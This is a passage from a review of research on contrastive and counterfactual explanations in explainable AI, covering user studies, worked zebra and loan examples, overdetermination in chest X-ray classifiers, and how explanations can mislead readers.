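One likely reason is that a contrastive tree can add a step. Suppose the agent is at height 6. With a complete tree, a person follows the branches and reads "up". With a contrastive tree, the person may reach "same as Alice", and must then remember that Alice moves up below height 10 and check that nothing is in the way. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind takes effort. However, they found no significant effect in a test of "contrast reference impact", listed in their appendix (*p* = 0.60).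 If, as the name suggests, this test compared questions that required remembering Alice's policy with questions that didn't, the extra step can't be the whole reason.

The results come from 51 of the original 87 participants. The other 36 were excluded because they failed the practice questions twice, so people who find decision trees difficult are missing from the data.

More importantly, the contrastive trees described the agent's whole policy as a list of exceptions to another policy, rather than answering a question like "Why did the agent go left here and not up?" A list of exceptions saves space if the reader already knows the other policy well, but participants had learned Alice's rule only minutes earlier and had no reason to expect the agent to follow it.

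### Trust and preference

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared contrastive and full explanations of single actions. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions using explicit goals, conditions it takes to be true, and preferences among options. It uses rules that people wrote rather than weights learned from data, so it isn't a trained classifier. A full explanation of its action can be short enough to read.

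In one of the paper's examples, an agent fetches its staff card in order to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card, either its own or a colleague's, was available, which getting coffee from the kitchen requires.
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
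- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If somebody asks why the agent fetched its own card and not a colleague's, it is enough to answer that the agent had its own card and preferred using that one. The answer can leave out the goal of getting coffee because both actions serve that goal.

Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations for 1,000 randomly generated agents. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length, however long the full one became.

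The experiment with people used a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. It divided 104 participants into three groups of about 35. One group saw full explanations, one saw contrastive explanations, and one saw none. The experiment measured trust, self-rated understanding, and whether people believed the system had done the right thing. It did not ask participants to predict what either system would do.

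People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust rating was 3.5 rather than 3.0 for the robot, and 3.67 rather than 3.17 for the drone. (A later paragraph of the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, which would make the differences 0.33 and 0.67 instead of 0.5 each.) Self-rated understanding was significantly higher in one of the six scenarios, and belief that the system had acted correctly was higher in two.

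These scattered results are weak evidence. Six tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive even if the explanations make no difference. After a standard correction for six tests, only one of the three scenario results would remain significant, a stronger belief that the robot had acted correctly in the first scenario. Winikoff also removed 27 people because their short and long answers about trust didn't agree. Careless participants may well give inconsistent answers, but removing people based on the outcome being measured can distort the result.

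Surprisingly, in two scenarios, people who saw a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw no explanation. There was no such difference for contrastive explanations. Winikoff speculates that long or complicated explanations lower confidence. Full explanations might also lower it by giving people more reasons to disagree with, which isn't necessarily bad. Both systems behaved sensibly in the scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a system that was making a mistake.

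When people saw both explanations side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios, preferred the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the last two. So the explanation that produced more trust wasn't always the one people preferred.

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, found similarly mixed preferences in a much smaller study. They asked 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, to rank explanations of why devices in a smart home or office had behaved unexpectedly. One kind gave the cause, for example that the lights were at 70% because only one person was in the room. The other described what would have produced the expected result, for example that the lights would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector. The devices followed fixed rules, and the study measured only preference.

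Participants did not clearly favor either causes or counterfactual explanations. They found causes easier to read, rating their wording 4.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.94 for counterfactual explanations, but rated the usefulness of the content about equally. They tended to prefer causes when the situation was urgent and counterfactual explanations when they wanted to change something. Because the study had so few participants and no tests of statistical significance, these results at most suggest when to offer each kind.

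### Bird watchers and a real classifier

Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani's *User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification* used a real image classifier, a neural network trained on 14,380 photographs of 66 bird species. The participants were 19 expert bird watchers in Southern California with a median of 13 years of experience.

The ordinary explanation was a LIME heat map marking the regions of a photograph that counted towards the predicted species. For the contrastive version, Soltani and colleagues made a second heat map for a similar species and subtracted it from the first. For example, subtracting the map for Barrow's goldeneye from the map for common goldeneye leaves the regions that count more towards the common goldeneye. The experiment used five pairs of species that people often confuse, so each foil was one that a bird watcher would naturally consider.

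Each expert saw 24 photographs twice, once with each kind of heat map. They named the species from a list of ten and rated the heat map on a seven-point scale. Here are the results:

| Measure | Ordinary heat map | Contrastive heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the areas I think are important (median) | 4.5 | 5 |
| I would recommend it for identifying this bird (median) | 4 | 5 |
| Species identified correctly | 84.9% | 86.0% |

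Both differences in ratings were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy, about a quarter of a photograph per person, was not. The experts were already good at the task and saw every bird twice, so an explanation could not help them much. Explanations might have helped beginners more.

The ratings also show only that the contrastive heat maps agreed better with what experts look for, not that they described the network's behavior more accurately. If the network had relied on the water behind the bird, an accurate heat map would have highlighted the water, and the experts would have rated it poorly.

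In a parallel study with 26 other bird watchers, Soltani and colleagues averaged the heat maps from 11 networks without using a foil. The median ratings rose from 4 to 5.5 and from 3 to 5, more than they did with the contrastive maps. Averaging brings in features that a single network can ignore, such as a marking on the wing when the head alone is enough to identify the bird. These experts therefore liked an explanation better for including more. We can't compare the gains directly, though, because different people took part in the two studies.

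### Why the results differ

Whether a contrastive explanation helps may depend on the length of the full one. The complete trees in the maze experiment had at most ten endpoints and fitted on a screen, and contrastive trees half that size were no faster to use. A contrast adds a fixed amount of work, because the reader has to think about Q as well as P, and a small reduction in length may not make up for it. The reduction grows with the length of the full explanation. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to compare better when the complete ones are much larger, and Winikoff's simulations show how large the reduction can become. But these studies don't establish how long the full explanation must be before people start to benefit.

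A large neural network is certainly past that point, because nobody can read its complete computation. The alternative to a contrastive explanation is therefore another partial explanation, one without a foil. Buçinca and colleagues and Soltani and colleagues made that comparison, and in both cases the contrast improved something. In the maze, however, the explanation was complete, and a person could read every answer from it. So it can be true both that complete explanations are better and that contrastive explanations are better than ordinary ones.

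The choice of foil also seems to matter. In one pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation compared turning the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to be turned, because the pancake had to be ready in either case. Someone wondering why the robot turned it now rather than later would have wanted that fact. People preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests that they hadn't been expecting a toss. In the exercise study, people learned more from a predicted foil than from a random one, but the difference was small and could be due to chance (*d* = 0.26, *p* = 0.09).

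In the exercise study, people whose own first choice served as the foil didn't learn significantly more than people given ordinary explanations (*d* = 0.16), even though that foil should match their expectation best. They also felt less competent and less in control than people who saw a predicted foil before choosing. Part of the reason may be that they received an ordinary explanation whenever their first choice agreed with the AI's. Hearing that "many people" would choose resistance training may also be easier to accept than hearing that you were wrong to choose it. So a foil that matches the person's expectation probably helps, but when and how a program presents it may matter too.

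Much of the remaining disagreement arises because studies measure different outcomes. A contrastive explanation should help most when the task is itself a comparison. Narayanan and colleagues describe an experiment by Amitai and Amir (2022) in which people had to pick the better of two agents. People chose more successfully after seeing where the agents disagreed than after seeing a complete summary of each. By contrast, someone predicting an agent's move anywhere in a maze needs information about every situation, including those in which the agent does what Alice would do.

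Winikoff also cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues. People didn't understand the car significantly better with contrastive explanations than with ordinary "why" explanations, but the contrastive ones did help them decide who was responsible for a collision or near miss. Blame usually depends on what someone should have done instead, so it makes sense that a contrast would help.

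None of the newer experiments tested whether answering "Why P not Q?" helps people predict a classifier's choices, which is the most direct benefit one would expect. To test this, researchers could explain to one group why a trained model classified an animal as a zebra and not a horse, give another group an equally long explanation of why it chose zebra, and ask both to predict how the model would classify new animals. These should include close calls between zebra and horse, where the contrastive group ought to do better, and animals that look like tigers, where it may do worse.

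## What does a "Why P not Q?" answer leave out, and when does that mislead?

A contrastive answer can be entirely true and still leave someone with false beliefs. How it misleads depends on what it omits, and some omissions are easier to fix than others.

### Evidence that P and Q share

Suppose the zebra classifier has a fourth feature, a grass background, which adds 2 to the scores for zebra and horse and nothing to the score for tiger. Without grass, an animal with stripes but no hooves or mane is a tiger, by 4 points to 3. On grass it scores 5 for zebra, 4 for tiger and 2 for horse, so the model calls it a zebra. Here is what separates zebra from each of the other classes for this animal:

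| | Stripes | Grass | Constant | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra minus horse | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Zebra minus tiger | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

"Stripes" is a correct answer to "Why zebra, not horse?" But the grass determined the prediction, and someone who suspected that the model relied on backgrounds would find no evidence of it in that answer.

The answer for a second foil, tiger, includes the grass. In general, if removing a feature changes the prediction from P to some class R, the removal must have changed P's margin over R, so the feature belongs in the answer to "Why P, not R?"

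It is hard to know which foil R to ask about. The more R resembles P, the shorter the answer and the more it leaves out, because the two have more in common. To check whether a model relies on grass, it is better to ask about an animal that lives somewhere else, even though the answer will be longer.

An explanation can also report what the two cases have in common along with how they differ. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) does this for description logic, a formal language for stating facts and rules about individuals and categories. In its example, a candidate gets a job interview if she is qualified and has published in a journal. She is qualified if she leads a research group or has funding. Alice got an interview and Bob didn't. The common part of the explanation is that both have published somewhere. The difference is that Alice published in a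 journal while Bob published elsewhere, and that only Alice has funding. Without the common part, the fact that Bob's venue isn't a journal would seem unrelated to him.

Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, make the opposite choice. Their definition also covers P-contrasts, such as why Bob counts as a theorist rather than an AI expert, and deliberately removes matching statements about the fact and the foil. In their example, a company hires people who are both qualified and AI experts. Alice and Bob are both qualified, so the explanation omits their qualifications and includes only that Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob doesn't.

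Both choices are defensible. The shorter answer is enough for Bob, who knows that he is qualified. Carol, who isn't qualified, could read the same answer, start publishing on machine learning, and still not get the job. Both groups tested their programs on knowledge bases, not on readers, so their results don't show how often people need the common part.

### Treating one comparison as a rule

Carol mistakenly applies an answer about one case to another. A reader could easily make the same mistake with "Because it has stripes" by concluding that striped animals are zebras, which is wrong about the animal with only stripes. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people generalize a counterfactual explanation of one input to other inputs that may be unrelated, which can make them overconfident.

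Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how well people notice what an explanation doesn't tell them. They recruited 200 people online and used four kinds of explanation: a description of the model itself, a plot of which inputs get which class, a counterfactual explanation, and a list of how important each feature is. The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree, both simple enough that every explanation was accurate, so any misunderstanding came from the reader and not from a poor approximation.

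For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and one about something it didn't. A counterfactual explanation, for example, gives the feature changes that would produce another outcome, but not how important those features are to the model. Participants found it easier to recognize what an explanation conveyed than what it left out. The plots and the lists of important features were the easiest to understand, but participants also read too much into them most often. Those who did so were more confident than those who noticed that the information was missing.

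Fewer people misread counterfactual explanations than the other kinds, but fewer people understood them too. This comparison is a little fragile because it rests on one pair of statements for each kind of explanation, and some statements may have been harder than others. The finding about confidence is more worrying, because a confident reader has no reason to ask further questions.

Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits explicitly or adding another explanation that covers them. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) develops the second idea, and points out that letting people explore a model gives them more information but doesn't guarantee that they understand it. For the striped animal, "zebra rather than horse because of its stripes" would pair well with "any animal with stripes and hooves is a zebra". The second explanation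 is safe to generalize because it gives a sufficient set of features, and it adds only hooves to the answer.

### When either of two features is enough

An effect is overdetermined if it has two or more causes, each of which would have been enough without the others. The usual example in philosophy is a window that shatters when two vandals throw rocks at it at the same moment. Neither vandal made the difference, since the other's rock alone would have broken the window.

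As with the two rocks, removing only the striped animal's hooves or only its mane leaves the label unchanged, so someone who changes one feature at a time will conclude that neither matters. The same test could miss bias in a model. If a lender's model refuses anyone whose postcode or first name suggests a particular ethnic group, and an applicant's postcode and name both do, changing only one of them won't reverse the refusal.

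White, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, looked for this pattern in chest X-rays. Their method, CLEAR Image, explains why a network diagnosed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, rather than finding nothing wrong:

1. A generative network produces a healthy-looking version of the same X-ray.
2. The program divides both images into matching segments.
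3. It replaces up to four segments of the original at a time with their healthy counterparts, and runs the classifier on each result.
4. It fits an equation that predicts the classifier's output from which segments are original and which are healthy.

For one X-ray, replacing either segment 4 or segment 11 alone left the probability of effusion unchanged. Replacing both lowered it to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. The equation had predicted 0.44.

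In another X-ray, the equation reveals overdetermination. With every segment healthy, the total was −4.9, a probability of less than 0.01. Restoring the original segment 9 added 11.7, bringing the total to 6.8. A probability of 0.99 needs a total of only 4.6, so segment 9 was enough by itself. Segment 11 was too.

White and colleagues tested the method on 95 X-rays and report that 17% were overdetermined in this way. They also counted how many segments they had to replace before the diagnosis changed:

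| Segments replaced | Share of X-rays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 24% |
| More than 4, or no change found | 5% |

So in 83% of cases no single segment would have changed the diagnosis, even though the program enlarges its segments when it can't find one that does. (The two 17% figures seem to match by coincidence.) The exact figures depend on how the program divides the image and how realistic the generated healthy X-rays are.

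A weighted sum like LIME's can't represent overdetermination. Suppose a probability is 0 when neither of two patches is present and 1 when either or both are. If we fit a weight to each patch and treat the four combinations equally, the best weight is 2/3. The sum then predicts 0.67 for one patch, which is too low, and 1.33 for both, which is too high to be a probability. CLEAR Image avoids this by passing the sum through the two-class version of softmax, so the probability levels off just below 1 as the sum keeps rising.

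A simple precaution is therefore to measure how much the margin changes, not just whether the label does. Removing the hooves lowers zebra's margin over tiger from 5 to 1, and removing the mane lowers it to 3, so both features are involved. The precaution fails if the model contains an "or". If zebra got 3 points for having hooves or a mane, and no extra for having both, removing only one would leave the margin unchanged. Features would then have to be removed in groups, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 segments, there are 6,195 ways to replace up to four of them.

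White and colleagues argue that counterfactuals alone can't reveal overdetermination, and that one also needs the equation. This claim seems too strong for the zebra example. The smallest change that produces a tiger removes both the hooves and the mane. A person who also knows that removing only one of them is not enough can work out that either feature alone rules out tiger. But an explanation that lists only the two changes leaves out the fact the reader needs, which is that neither change is enough by itself.

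### Many correct answers and who chooses among them

Only one smallest change turns the striped animal, with its three features, into a horse. But most models have far more features, and a refused applicant may have dozens of ways to get a loan. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one applicant in an Australian credit dataset, and the algorithms produced widely varying explanations.

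Attributions vary too. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs of SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, could produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction by the same model, even when the model's confidence was very high. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that explanations of different models can differ about which features mattered, even when the models make the same predictions. If every hooved animal in a zoo has a mane and no other animal does, a model that uses only hooves and a model that uses only manes will make the same predictions for all the animals, but the explanations will differ.

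Some of this variation comes from choices that look purely technical. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that finding the nearest approved applicant means deciding how much income is equivalent to a year in the same job. Suppose an applicant would get a loan with $7,500 more income or with one more year in her job. Waiting is the smaller change if a lender's data make a year equivalent to $5,000, but the raise is smaller if they make it equivalent to $10,000. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give her different advice, and neither scale takes account of how hard each change would be for her.

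The lender may also choose the foil. An applicant who asks "Why wasn't I approved?" hasn't specified an interest rate, and Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could explain how to qualify for an expensive loan because that loan is the most profitable. The applicant might never learn that a cheaper loan was possible, or that it required something different, such as reducing her debts. Even a well-meaning lender would need to know about her health, family and plans to choose the most useful explanation, and collecting that information would invade her privacy.

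A provider can also choose an explanation dishonestly. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary lender who tells a woman that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, but the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, and by that standard should have given her the one about gender. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one available under the provider's own criterion.

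Hinns and colleagues found that outsiders can rarely detect when a provider deliberately selects which explanations to give. Honest explanations vary so much from run to run that deliberate selection often has a smaller effect than chance. In one simulation, an auditor who had the provider's full stated procedure found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, although 8 of the first 100 revealed the selection. Recipients who see only their own explanations can almost never detect it. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more trust in rules that limit the choice beforehand, such as standard procedures that others can reproduce, than in inspecting explanations afterwards.

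Another response is to give people several explanations. Wachter and colleagues recommended this in 2017 because a varied set is often more informative than the single closest change. It would also have made the lender's omission harder, though a dishonest provider can choose a set to mislead, just as it can a single answer. Barocas and colleagues warn that a person with enough explanations could reconstruct the model, so companies that want to keep it secret will give only a few.

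Disagreement can be useful to people who have full access. *XALIGN* (2026) argues that differences between explanations give insight into the model and aren't simply failures. *GRANITE* (2026) traces some of these differences to specific causes, such as interactions between features or features that tend to occur together, and searches for groups of inputs on which the methods agree. In the earlier example, where stripes and hooves together earned extra points, erasure and integrated gradients disagreed about the hooves. An engineer who finds out why learns that the two features interact. An applicant who receives two conflicting letters is unlikely to find out why they conflict.

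More precise criteria don't always settle which explanation to prefer, because they can conflict and someone still has to decide which matters most. Koopmann and colleagues consider preferring the smallest difference, the largest common part, or the fewest contradictions with what is known about the foil. In the interview example, one explanation has Bob getting funding and another has him leading Alice's research group. They tie on the first criterion. The group explanation does better on the second because the two candidates would then share more facts, but it does worse on the third because Bob is a postdoc and the rules don't allow postdocs to lead groups.

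### Answers about the model and answers about the world

The zebra classifier will label a horse with painted stripes a zebra. The answer "it would have been a zebra if it had stripes" therefore describes the model correctly, but painting stripes on a horse does not make it a zebra. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes what the model "believes" and can be stated without knowing whether the feature causes anything.

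Whether this matters depends on what the person wants. A loan applicant may only want to change the prediction, because it decides whether she gets the money. But changing the prediction doesn't help a patient, since a drug that lowers a fever might change a program's diagnosis from flu to a cold without affecting the virus.

*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested whether people confuse the two. The study asked 93 people to advise Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group only answered questions about nine factors, such as having an advanced degree, wearing expensive clothes or owning an office plant. A second group was also told that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group was told this too, and received a counterfactual explanation for each factor.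 One explanation said that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

People in the third group were more willing to recommend that Tom act on the factors to try to earn more, but they didn't differ significantly from the second group in how well they expected the factors to predict salary. So the explanations seem to have changed people's beliefs about what causes a higher salary, but not about what correlates with one. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation, and didn't appear for education or for working in the public or private sector, which people already thought worth acting on.

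A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same effect and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described those correlations and not the causes of higher salaries. Their willingness to recommend action fell to about the level of people who had seen no explanations. This is encouraging because such a note is easy to add. But the researchers gave the note its own page and reminded people of it before each set of questions, which is more attention than a warning in a bank's letter usually gets. The AI system was also imaginary, and its explanations treated every factor as favorable, including the office plant.

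Advice can also fail for people who care only about the prediction, because changing one feature can change others. Suppose a lender gives one point for every £10,000 of income and half a point for every year in the current job, and requires 5 points. An applicant with £40,000 and one year has 4.5. The lender tells her, correctly, that £45,000 would have been enough. She finds a new job at £45,000, her years in the job fall to zero, and she has 4.5 points again. If she had stayed another year in her old job, without a raise, she would have had 5. She may not know that the lender counts years in the job. Barocas and colleagues use a similar case to argue that an explanation should include what the person must not change.

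They describe two further ways sound advice can go wrong. The lender may retrain the model before she reapplies. Or the model may favor people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so someone who stays longer than advised can end up worse off.

Some of these problems have practical solutions. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the combined effect of a change in income and the career change that would produce it. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have also argued that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. A promise would solve the problem of retraining, but it would help the applicant who changed jobs only if the lender also promised to ignore her shorter time in the new job.

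### Feeling that one understands

People overrate their understanding of everyday objects as well as of AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarizes a study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in which people felt they knew how bicycles, zippers and similar objects worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Michael Chromik and colleagues similarly found that people who were given explanations of a model felt they understood it, but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. Xuan and colleagues add that the explanations in that study covered single predictions, and that people drew conclusions from them about the whole model.

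Beginners may be especially likely to be misled. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with people, cites a study in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. Beginners are also the most likely to receive a short explanation, since experts can ask for more.

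There is only indirect evidence that explanations mislead people because they are short. Tešić and Hahn cite psychological research suggesting that simpler explanations have a stronger influence on what people believe. They expect that counterfactuals with several changes would mislead people less than their own, which changed one feature at a time, but they didn't test this. Xuan and colleagues found that the explanations people understood most easily were also the most misleading, but easy explanations aren't necessarily short, and a plot of every possible decision contains more information than a single counterfactual. The survey also cites a study in which people got the best idea of a model's predictions from moderately detailed explanations, so adding more detail doesn't reliably help.

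A better check is to ask readers to use the explanation. After reading that an animal is a zebra rather than a horse because of its stripes, they could guess how the model would classify an animal given only that it has stripes. If they guess "zebra", the program can show them the tiger, which also has stripes.
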